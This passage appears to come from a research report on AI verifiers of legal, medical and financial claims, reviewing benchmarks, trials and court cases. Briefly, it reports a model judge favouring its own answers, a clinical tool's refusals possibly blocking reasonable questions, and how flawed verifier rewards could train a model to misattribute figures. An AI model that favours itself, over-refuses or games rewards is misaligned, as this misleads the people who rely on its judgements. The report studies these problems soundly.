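The result is much weaker evidence about Lexis and Westlaw, because neither company's tools were in the study. Vals AI invited the most widely used vendors, and some had signed up for legal research in an earlier study, but they chose not to take part once it became a separate test. Participants could also withdraw before publication, which would inflate the published scores if weak products were more likely to leave. The three legal products also don't represent the full value of the largest databases. Vals AI suggests that proprietary collections like the ones behind these products may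 consist mainly of public data, while a Westlaw subscription adds headnotes and KeyCite.

Vals AI also made searching easier by including the relevant jurisdiction in each question. A real claim may leave it out, and a verifier that looks up California law for a claim about Texas can reach the wrong verdict. On average, the products scored 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions than on the other questions, though ChatGPT did equally well on both.

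ChatGPT had better sources than the legal tools on only one type of question, those that needed the latest information. The legal tools often search only their own databases. A paid database can be more authoritative than the web but may not yet include guidance an agency has just issued. A verifier could search both, as long as it prefers the official document to a news story or blog post about it.

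In eight cases, ChatGPT couldn't find the right document. It often answered from memory instead, and some of these answers earned partial credit. Partial credit is reasonable for a research assistant that admits what it couldn't find, since the user can follow up. But a verifier that answered from memory would be giving a verdict without evidence. It should abstain or at least mark the verdict as coming from memory, though that could lower its score under this system.

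The lawyers scored lower than ChatGPT, though they probably had access to commercial databases. They wrote shorter answers and often lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer, but they received fewer zero scores than the AI products. A verifier that only has to say whether one statement is right wouldn't lose points for brevity, so the lawyers' lower score doesn't show that ChatGPT is better at checking legal claims.

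The four products differ in their models, instructions, search methods and sources, so a weak model with an excellent database could get the same score as a strong model using the web. To measure what the database adds, Vals AI would have to run the same language model once with the legal database and once with web search, then compare its verdicts on the same claims.

### A randomised trial with law students

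In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested whether such tools improve the work people hand in. Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. They used Vincent AI (vLex's legal tool with retrieval), o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) or no AI.

According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks in each condition, and the researchers randomised which tools went with which tasks. With this design, a few unusually good students couldn't make one tool look better than the others. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports 137 students in the published version. If all of them finished every task, each condition produced 274 pieces of work.

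Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis. Schwarcz and colleagues report that Vincent AI did not add hallucinations. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) says the hallucination rate with Vincent AI was roughly the same as with no AI, and that o1-preview introduced new hallucinations.

*Ready for Primetime* (2025), published by the vendor vLex, makes the stronger claim that Vincent AI hallucinated less than the students did on their own. This could be true of the raw counts, but if hallucinations were rare, a handful of cases could change the order. It is safer to rely on the finding that Vincent AI added few or no hallucinations.

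The trial supports the idea that retrieval helps with sources, which is also where the legal tools did better in Vals AI's test. But Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in more than retrieval, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from vLex's database. Students may also have noticed and deleted invented cases before the work was graded, and those errors wouldn't appear in the results. A verifier in a training run has no student to correct it, so its error rate could be higher than the trial suggests.

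Schwarcz and colleagues propose combining a reasoning model with legal retrieval, which would suit a verifier. In the 2024 Westlaw results, most hallucinations involved a reasoning error, which a model with better reasoning might have avoided. Nearly half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations involved poor retrieval. Better reasoning would help with those only if the model used it to search again when the first results didn't settle the question.

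### False citations filed by lawyers with licensed tools

The 2025 sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm*, from the federal court for central California (C.D. Cal.), concerns a ten-page brief in an insurance dispute. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases don't exist. A senior lawyer had prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool. He sent it to colleagues at another firm without telling them he had used AI, and they put its citations into the brief without checking them.

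Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, found the problem when he looked up some of the cases on Westlaw. One was *Booth v. Allstate*, supposedly a California decision. He tried the citation, then searched the California and Ninth Circuit collections for the parties' names, but found nothing. Another case, *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, was real, but a long quotation the brief attributed to it didn't appear in the opinion.

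Wilner asked the lawyers about those two citations, and they filed a new version that corrected them but left about half a dozen other errors. He later struck the briefs, denied the client the documents she had sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

A verifier with access to Westlaw could have caught most of these errors before filing. Wilner's failed searches for *Booth* were strong evidence that the case did not exist, because Westlaw has nearly all published California appeals decisions. The false quotation from *National Steel* would be even easier to catch, since a program can compare it with the opinion. Some of the other errors were only wrong page numbers, which a strict citation check would flag but a check of the legal claim would not.

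The false citations often supported sound legal points. The lawyers found real decisions from other states for the proposition they had attributed to *Booth*, and Wilner agreed that the brief's account of the law was close to correct. A verifier that checked only whether the legal claims were true might have approved much of the brief. Even the lawyers' sworn corrections placed *Boone v. Vanliner*, a 2001 Ohio Supreme Court decision, in volume 9 of the state's reports instead of volume 91. A verifier that looked up only the citation might have flagged a real case as invented, so it should also search for the case name.

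The C.D. Cal. record in *Lacey* doesn't establish that a licensed tool invented cases. The senior lawyer declared that he didn't know whether a tool had returned false information or he had copied it wrongly. If a tool was responsible, it could have been Gemini, which he used for general internet research. The record does show that access to Westlaw didn't prevent the false filing, because nobody used it to look up the citations.

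*U.S. v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, is more direct evidence about a licensed tool. LLRX reports that a lawyer's staff prepared a brief with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, so probably with the newer product. The brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments, but the cases in it were real, so a verifier that checked only whether they existed would have approved every citation. The court criticised the lawyer for leaving his staff to supervise the AI's work.

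Access to the opinions would have made the false quotations easy to catch, but not the misleading arguments. A lawyer can quote an opinion exactly and leave out the next sentence, which limits the rule to different facts. To catch that, the verifier has to judge whether the surrounding text changes the meaning, and legal tools often failed at this kind of reading in the 2024 tests.

These cases show that false citations can reach a court even when the lawyers have licensed tools, but they don't show how often this happens. Vals AI counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which court submissions prepared with AI contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. That count covers all AI tools, and nobody knows how many submissions lawyers have prepared with AI. The reported cases would be about 0.37% of the total if there were 100,000 submissions, but only 0.037% if there were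 a million.

The reported cases are also not a random sample, because they leave out errors that lawyers fixed before filing and errors that no judge or opponent noticed. Lawyers may not disclose which tool they used unless a court asks, and a lawyer who used several may not know which one made the mistake. To estimate how often licensed tools lead to false filings, researchers would need to draw briefs at random, find out how the lawyers prepared them, and check every citation against the original opinion.

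## Blind ratings of clinical reference tools by physicians

In June 2026, two research groups published studies in which physicians rated answers from clinical AI tools and general-purpose models without knowing which system had written each one. The general models did better in one study, and a clinical tool did better in the other. Physicians in both studies rated whole answers, so neither study directly measures how well a verifier would judge a single claim.

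The clinical tools were UpToDate Expert AI, which answers from the UpToDate reference, and OpenEvidence, a chatbot that searches medical literature and cites it. Both use RAG. An individual subscription to UpToDate Expert AI costs about $699 a year, while OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising.

### The study that favoured general models

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their paper, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The general models had search tools enabled, so they did not have to rely on memory alone.

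The researchers used 500 exam-style questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from HealthBench (OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations), and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. The three general models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. For the clinicians' queries, three physicians randomly assigned from a group of 12 in the US graded each answer. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4, and flagged any harmful content or hallucination.

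Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate Expert AI, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT and Claude also outscored both clinical tools.

| System | HealthBench score | Physicians' average (1 to 4) | Clinicians' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% |
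| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% |

The physicians' average ratings are fairly close, but all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overview, the free summary shown with ordinary search results, averaged 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools.

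The physicians agreed much less about individual answers. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20, although their scores were usually within a point of each other. Averaging about 300 ratings per system removes much of this noise, but all of it would remain if a developer used one physician's score as the correct label for a training example.

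Some of OpenEvidence's deficit comes from its clarity score, which averaged only 2.84, and has little to do with its evidence. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them.

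The physicians' written comments show the same pattern. The researchers sorted comments on low-scoring answers by type of error, sometimes counting one comment under several types. Comments on OpenEvidence included 15 mentions of incomplete content, 13 of disorganised writing and 12 of missing safety information, but only four of factual errors. GPT-5.2 and Claude each had three mentions of factual errors. Comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so these counts aren't error rates. They do suggest that a verifier would encounter omissions in OpenEvidence's answers more often than false statements.

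The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations, but with 100 queries the study could easily have missed a real difference. A system with no hallucinations in 100 answers could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, which would matter to a developer using its answers to check thousands of claims.

### When UpToDate Expert AI refuses

A clinician has reason to give a low score to a tool that doesn't answer, but for a verifier, declining to answer may be sound. *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026), which UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, posted a month before the study appeared, argues that clinical AI has to acknowledge when there isn't an answer.

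The refusals could account for all of UpToDate Expert AI's deficit, depending on how the physicians scored them. If every refusal received a 1, UpToDate's other answers (81% of the total) averaged about 3.68, and those of Gemini, which refused 1% to 3% of queries, averaged about 3.65 to 3.70. If refusals averaged 2, UpToDate's other answers averaged 3.44 and would still trail.

A refusal by UpToDate isn't necessarily sound. The clinicians had typed these queries into a general chatbot, so some may have fallen outside the scope of a clinical reference. In other cases, UpToDate's search may have missed an answer it contained, or a safety filter may have blocked a reasonable question. To find out, someone would have to look up each refused question in UpToDate by hand. The general models' results on the same questions would also help show what a verifier should do after a refusal. If the models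 answered correctly from the web, the verifier could try UpToDate first and then search the web. If they were mostly wrong, it would do better to leave those claims for a person.

### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with three general models with web search: Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026, and 187 from HealthBench. The questions included what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass and whether a patient with asthma is due another pneumonia vaccine.

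In all, 149 physicians from 36 states rated answers to questions in their own specialties. Each saw two answers side by side and said which was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. Two-thirds of the physicians were assigned to see only the text, and the rest also saw the citations.

The main result is the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that won 50%, lost 25% and tied the rest would have a win difference of 25 points.

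| Dimension | OpenEvidence, text only | OpenEvidence, with citations | Best general model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | −1.5 (Claude) |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 | 3.5 (Gemini) |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | 59.3 | −2.7 (Gemini) |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 3.1 (Gemini) |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 | 0.5 (Gemini) |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point win difference on accuracy measures physicians' preferences, not how many more answers it got right. When the physicians compared it with Claude, they preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 38% of the time and otherwise preferred Claude's or called the answers about equal. When the researchers counted only ratings of "much better" or "much worse", OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 9.6 points.

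When physicians rate one answer as more accurate than another, that doesn't show that either contains a false statement. Both may state the right dose, for example, but one may include a caveat that the other omits. A verifier has to check whether each statement is true, so both answers can pass even if every physician prefers the same one.

Physicians in the text-only group rated the quality of sources without seeing the citations, though they could react to sources named in the text, such as particular guidelines. A developer therefore can't use their ratings to determine whether the linked documents were good or supported the answer's claims. Physicians also agreed less on ease of verification than on any other dimension. They scored 0.09 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 on the other dimensions.

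### OpenEvidence's part in the second study

OpenEvidence approached Feng and colleagues three days after the NYU study came out, according to Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them* (2026). None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, but OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers fixed their statistical methods in advance, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Feng and colleagues have published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can repeat the analysis.

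Who took part may have biased the ratings, and publishing the data can't correct that. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 finished. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised or liked its style. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 22.6 points among graders without accounts and 33.8 among those with accounts. Familiarity may have raised the score, but it doesn't explain the whole lead.

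Answer length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead either. Physicians tended to favour longer answers, which hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence still had a positive win difference of 17 points on accuracy when its own answer was the shorter one.

### Why the results differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | A hospital's private GPT | OpenEvidence |
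| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to clinical tools | By hand in a browser | API (a programming interface) |
| Date of clinical answers | Autumn 2025 and February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Rating | Each answer scored separately | Two answers compared |

In each study, the real queries came from users of the kind of product that won. People learn what a tool is good at and may take different questions to different tools. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence set were much longer. Neither set is a neutral sample of what physicians want to know, let alone of the claims a medical verifier would receive.

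The source of the questions can't fully explain why the results differ, because both studies also used HealthBench. On those questions, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model in the NYU study, but physicians in the second study preferred it, with a win difference of 14 points on accuracy. The studies sampled HealthBench separately, but the larger difference is probably in the grading. Language models applied fixed criteria in the NYU study, while specialists in the second study chose between two answers.

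The second study used newer releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, which should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to win, so the general models' versions don't explain the reversal. But OpenEvidence had also changed. The NYU team compared general models from February 2026 with some clinical tool benchmark answers collected in autumn 2025, and a gap of a few months can affect a comparison like this.

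The researchers used the tools through a browser, which may also have affected the results. One of the journal's reviewers objected that answers from a browser can reflect hidden instructions and length limits that don't affect an API. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because layout is part of what a clinician gets. Feng and colleagues instead displayed every answer in the same format. Their test is closer to a verifier's situation, because an answer's layout makes no difference to a program that extracts facts from it.

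### What reviewers and companies objected to

The first version of the NYU study had no physician ratings. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the only grader of the HealthBench answers. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that OpenAI had supplied HealthBench, its grader and one of the leading models being tested. The reviewer also pointed out that general models might have seen the public questions in training. The NYU team responded by adding the 100 clinicians' queries and the panel of three models. They accept that some bias remains and now treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence.

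Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, has made much the same objection about training data. He says the study compared models that had seen the answers with one whose developers had chosen not to use them. This is a fair objection to the MedQA and HealthBench scores, but it doesn't apply to the clinicians' queries, which were never public.

OpenEvidence also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that, according to the company, the researchers had asked for API access to power a competing product inside NYU, and the paper appeared after it refused. The company has asked the journal for a retraction and an apology. Oermann says the researchers disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required and stand by the study. A rival product would be a reason to examine the choice of queries closely, but it wouldn't alone explain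 why all 12 physicians, who didn't know which systems they were rating, ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

UpToDate objects that the sample was small, that outsiders can't reproduce the study, and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers released their grading criteria and some sample queries but not the full set. The lack of a standard matters most for a verifier, because the physicians' scores record their opinions of an answer, and a physician who remembers an outdated dose may mark the current one as wrong. The second study has the same weakness. Half of its ratings took about two minutes or less, which leaves little time to check two answers against the literature.

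Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who worked on neither study, told Spichak that general models get higher overall ratings because they write more fluently. That may be true of the NYU results, but fluency alone can't explain why physicians in the other study preferred OpenEvidence to similar models.

### A third comparison, based on harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 cases in ten specialties, based on real requests in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice. It lists 4,249 things a physician might do in these cases, such as order a test or start a drug. Three physicians rated how beneficial or harmful each action would be. An answer contains a severe error if it recommends a very harmful action or leaves out an essential one.

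In the July 2026 version, clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models, according to Palmer. UpToDate Expert AI was not among the clinical tools, so of the three studies, only the NYU study tested a tool built on UpToDate.

This result supports the second study without relying on queries from OpenEvidence's own users. Wu and colleagues also entered some of the cases into clinical products by hand. Wherever they had both results, the tool did worse by hand than through its API. They ran the two tests in different months, so product updates could explain the difference, but the finding gives some support to the reviewer's concern about browsers in the NYU study.

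Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, which is a problem for a verifier that checks an answer claim by claim. If an answer correctly describes a patient's drug but never mentions the urgent test she needs, every claim passes. To catch the omission, the verifier would need a list of what a good answer must contain. Here, the physicians supplied that list for each case. A database entry on the patient's condition might supply part of it, but the verifier would still have to work out which recommendations apply to her.

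As in Vals AI's legal test, the products differ in more than their sources, so none of the three comparisons isolates the value of licensed text. In the harm study, instructions that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. The researchers think the clinical tools already had carefully tailored instructions, so their lead could come partly from those instructions. UpToDate's low score in the NYU study could come from its language model rather than its reference.

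Adam Rodman, a physician and co-author of the harm study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up facts such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A similar division might suit a verifier. Checking "the starting dose is 500 mg" requires finding the right page, while checking "this patient should switch drugs" requires several pages and a judgement about how they apply. The three studies don't report results for these two kinds of claim, so they don't show whether the division would work.

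### Language models as judges

Hiring specialists is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to grade medical answers. Feng and colleagues tested this practice by giving the three general models the same pairs of answers the physicians had judged. The models generally rated OpenEvidence best, as the physicians had, but they ranked the other systems differently and showed larger differences between them.

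The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Four systems make six pairs, so the average tau shows roughly how many pairs a judge put in the same order as the physicians.

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
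| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the physicians ranked them last on every dimension. Combining three judges didn't fix the problem. This is a serious concern for anyone who uses a model's verdicts to train the same model or a closely related one, because the training could reinforce answers that the judge prefers and specialists don't.

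These correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that reversed the two got a lower correlation because of a difference that may not exist. The judges also saw only the question and the two answers, and ran with minimal reasoning. A verifier that looked up the evidence might agree with specialists more often.

The grader's results in the harm study support that idea. Wu and colleagues used Gemini models to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated. The grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.78 that physicians reached with one another. Its task was easier because it only had to identify whether an answer recommended good care, not determine what good care was. A database could similarly help a verifier by letting it compare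 a claim with a written recommendation instead of making a medical judgement, but only if the database contains a recommendation specific enough to settle the claim.

In the same study, mixed teams of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that reviewed one another's advice did better than models that reviewed their own. The order of the models mattered, and a weak final reviewer could make the advice worse. A developer would therefore have reason to check a model's advice with a strong verifier from a different company.

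### Do the cited sources support the answers?

The NYU and harm studies didn't assess citations. In the second study, showing the citations raised OpenEvidence's win difference on ease of verification from 26 to 60 points. The two figures come from different groups of physicians, but the increase is large enough to suggest that physicians found the citations useful or reassuring. It doesn't show that they opened the papers, and seeing the citations may have helped some of them guess which system had written the answer.

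In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They found no confirmed cases of invented references, but three abstracts had attribution errors. Most of the references were recent and came from influential journals. A verifier that only looked for fake citations would therefore have rejected almost none of them.

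But the researchers did not check whether the references supported the answers, which would have been a lot of work with an average of 33 citations per answer. A citation to a real trial in a leading journal can still be misgrounded, for example if the trial studied adults and the claim is about children.

An older study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), did test whether cited sources support a model's statements. About 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the rates are probably lower today. The unsupported statements also weren't necessarily false.

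Vendors have begun to offer their own checks. Wolters Kluwer says it tests whether UpToDate Expert AI's answers stay within its approved clinical content, but its post gives no scores. Palmer reports that in July 2026 OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. Doximity has physician specialists review a subset of its answers.

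A verifier could use such a grade to decide which answers to examine first, but the grade describes the whole answer. An answer can cite a large, well-run trial and still misstate the dose the patients took, so the verifier has to check the dose against the trial report.

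## Financial questions answered with and without a data feed

One test in finance comes much closer to isolating the value of a licensed source than any of the legal or medical tests. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) put the same 500 questions to AI agents that had only web search and to agents that also had a structured financial database. The database belongs to Daloopa, where both researchers work. Daloopa extracts figures from the filings, earnings releases and investor presentations of more than 4,000 public companies.

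Each question asks for one number, such as Stryker's amortization of intangible assets in fiscal 2020 or the raw materials inventory of the German company Covestro at the end of that year. Agents reached the database through three MCP tools. One finds the company's identifier, another lists the data series that match keywords, and the last returns the values of a series for chosen periods.

Kim and Huang tested three models with and without the database, and with extended reasoning on and off. They tested a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only with the database, for a total of 14 configurations. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so its "off" results use the low setting.

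| Model | Reasoning on, web only | Reasoning on, with database | Reasoning off, web only | Reasoning off, with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% | 23.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% | 64.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 86.0% | Not tested | 81.8% |

With reasoning on, the database raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 18 points, Gemini's by 21 and Claude Opus's by 71. All three reached about 90%.

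### Why Claude gained so much

Claude's web tool returned only short snippets from search results. The other two models could open full pages and read tables in PDF files, where companies publish most of their detailed figures. With only the web, Claude left 55% of the questions unanswered, either declining to answer or searching until it ran out of time. In one case, a snippet contained the requested revenue figure, $45.2 billion, but Claude replied that it couldn't verify the figure from a primary source.

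The table below lists the cases where the model gave up separately from wrong answers, because a verifier that gives up is abstaining. It assumes that the rates Kim and Huang report for giving up apply to the runs with reasoning on.

| Model, web only | Correct | Gave up | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 55% | About 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 8% | About 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | Under 1% | About 30% |

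Claude gave wrong answers about as often as the other two. But when it answered, it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.2 and about 70% for Gemini, so persistence alone wouldn't have closed the gap. Kim and Huang attribute about half of the 71 points to giving up and half to the snippets. These causes are hard to separate, because an agent that can't open a page has good reason to doubt a snippet.

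The gains of 18 and 21 points are therefore a better measure of what a data feed adds to a competent web search. They are still large, since the database removed about two-thirds of the errors GPT-5.2 and Gemini made without it.

The researchers drew the questions from Daloopa's own records, so the database held every answer. If a feed held only half of the figures a verifier needed, and the verifier used the web for the rest, GPT-5.2's gain would shrink from 18 points to about nine. Even that estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the verifier recognises when the feed lacks a figure.

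The sampling also favoured obscure figures. One question was how many laser projection systems of a particular type Imax added to its backlog in 2018, a number that few web pages mention. A verifier checking news stories would gain less from the feed, because news stories more often cite figures such as a large company's annual revenue, which hundreds of pages report.

The grading gave the database a small additional advantage. GPT-5.2 graded every answer, and the researchers then reviewed by hand the 524 answers from database-equipped agents that it had marked wrong, overturning 13. They didn't review the web-only answers marked wrong, but correcting those at the same rate would raise the web scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini by less than a point. They also didn't estimate how often the grader marked a wrong answer correct. Because Daloopa's figure was the reference answer, any mistake in it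 would have counted against an agent that found the right figure elsewhere.

### A true claim about the year to March 2023

The best configuration, Claude Opus with reasoning and the database, got 46 of the 500 questions wrong. Kim and Huang traced each error using the query records. In 29 cases Claude retrieved a figure for the wrong period, in nine it chose the wrong series, and in one it got the sign wrong. The other seven errors had various causes.

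One of the period errors concerned revenue for the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. Daloopa labels a fiscal year by the calendar year in which it starts, so it stores April 2022 to March 2023 as "2022FY". Claude queried "2023FY" and got the revenue for the year that ended in March 2024.

Suppose a verifier made the same query to check the claim that a company's revenue was ¥100 billion in the year ended March 2023. The claim is true, but revenue grew to ¥112 billion the next year, and the query returns that figure. The verifier would reject the true claim and approve the false claim that revenue was ¥112 billion for the earlier year. If its verdicts were used as a training reward, the model being trained would get more reward for companies like this one by attributing each figure to the previous year.

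Companies also label fiscal years differently. Sony calls the year that ended in March 2023 fiscal 2022, and Toyota calls it fiscal 2023. A verifier can avoid the problem by using each period's end date and converting it to the vendor's label only when it sends the query. This requires knowing the vendor's convention and when each company's year ends. Daloopa's tools didn't document the convention. Kim and Huang think better documentation could prevent nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors, but they didn't rerun the test with it.

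The results by fiscal year-end fit this explanation. Claude answered about 96% of the questions correctly for companies whose fiscal year matches the calendar year, inside and outside the US.

| End of fiscal year | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December, US companies | Not given | 95.6% |
| December, non-US companies | Not given | 95.8% |
| September | 42 | 78.6% |
| March | 17 | 64.7% |
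| Unknown, US companies | 14 | 92.9% |
| Unknown, non-US companies | 27 | 77.8% |

Only 17 questions involved March year-ends, so the true accuracy for them could be between about 41% and 83%. But the drop is large enough to matter when checking claims about Japanese companies, many of which have fiscal years that end in March. It also accounts for most of the difference in accuracy between US companies (93.4%) and non-US companies (87.8%).

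The database also files a company's guidance under the period when the company announced it, not the period the guidance covers. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. An agent that searched under that quarter found $60 million, from a later announcement. Some annual totals, including Marriott Vacations' timeshare sales for 2020, are stored only under the fourth quarter, so a query for the full year missed them.

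When Claude chose the wrong series, it usually picked a closely related one, such as gross production instead of net production, or one component instead of the total. The names can be so similar that a verifier also needs the definitions. For example, "net revenue", "total revenue" and "revenue from operations" may be three separate lines in the same company's accounts.

Retrieval errors like these mostly cause a verifier to reject true claims. Suppose it checks 800 true and 200 false claims about single figures and retrieves the wrong figure 9.2% of the time, as Claude did. It would reject about 74 of the true claims. It would rarely approve a false one, because the wrong figure it retrieved would have to match the one in the claim.

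A verifier also has an advantage over the agents in this test, because the claim already contains a number. If the figure it retrieves doesn't match, it can check neighbouring years and similar series. Finding ¥100 billion under the previous year's label would strongly suggest that the label is wrong, not the claim. The verifier would still have to confirm the dates, or it would approve claims that attach a real figure to the wrong year.

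### When the first query fails

After finding the company, an agent has to search for the right data series. Accuracy was lower when the agent's first search for the series missed it.

| Model, with database and reasoning | Accuracy after a successful first search | Accuracy after a failed first search | First searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 79.1% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.6% | 85.3% | 81.0% |
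| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 87.2% |

The agents usually recovered from a failed search by trying again, which took Claude 4 to 18 more calls. A verifier that abstained after one empty search would lose all of those answers. Judging from the accuracy figures, about 31 of Claude's 46 errors came after a successful first search. In those cases, the search returned the right series, but Claude chose another one or asked for the wrong period.

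Kim and Huang re-ran 58 of the failed searches without specifying a period. The right series appeared in 26 of them, so the period filter had been hiding it. In the other 32, the agent's keywords didn't match the vendor's name for the metric. A simple fix for the first problem is to search for the series without a date and choose the period afterwards. For the second, the vendor could add synonyms to its search, or the verifier could try several phrasings.

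### An experiment with LSEG data

Mansouri and colleagues built their own connector to LSEG and tested it on FinDER, a set of 5,703 questions about company reports. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. They focused on 990 questions about financial statements, because their tools supplied mainly figures and their licence did not cover the text of company filings. They also ran the other 4,713 questions, on subjects such as risk, governance and accounting policy.

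A language model judged whether the material the tools returned was relevant to the question. The last row of the table isn't in the paper but follows from the other rows.

| | Financial statements | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 990 | 4,713 |
| Marked accurate | 69.7% | 50% |
| Questions with relevant material | 668 (67%) | 636 (13%) |
| Marked accurate, with relevant material | 73.8% | 47.6% |
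| Marked accurate, without it | About 61% | About 50% |

On questions about topics other than financial statements, answers based on relevant material got no higher marks than the rest. If the marks measured accuracy well, the evidence would have been useless for these questions, which is hard to believe.

The grading instructions are the most likely explanation. They required the grader to accept an answer that showed "the same or partially the same data" as the reference answer, and to reject one only if it was incorrect and failed to address any aspect of the reference. A vague answer about a company's risks will nearly always touch on some aspect of the reference, so it is harder to mark wrong than an answer with a specific figure. GPT-4o mini also graded its own answers. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy outside financial statements would look "misleadingly high" without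 a check on the relevance of the material.

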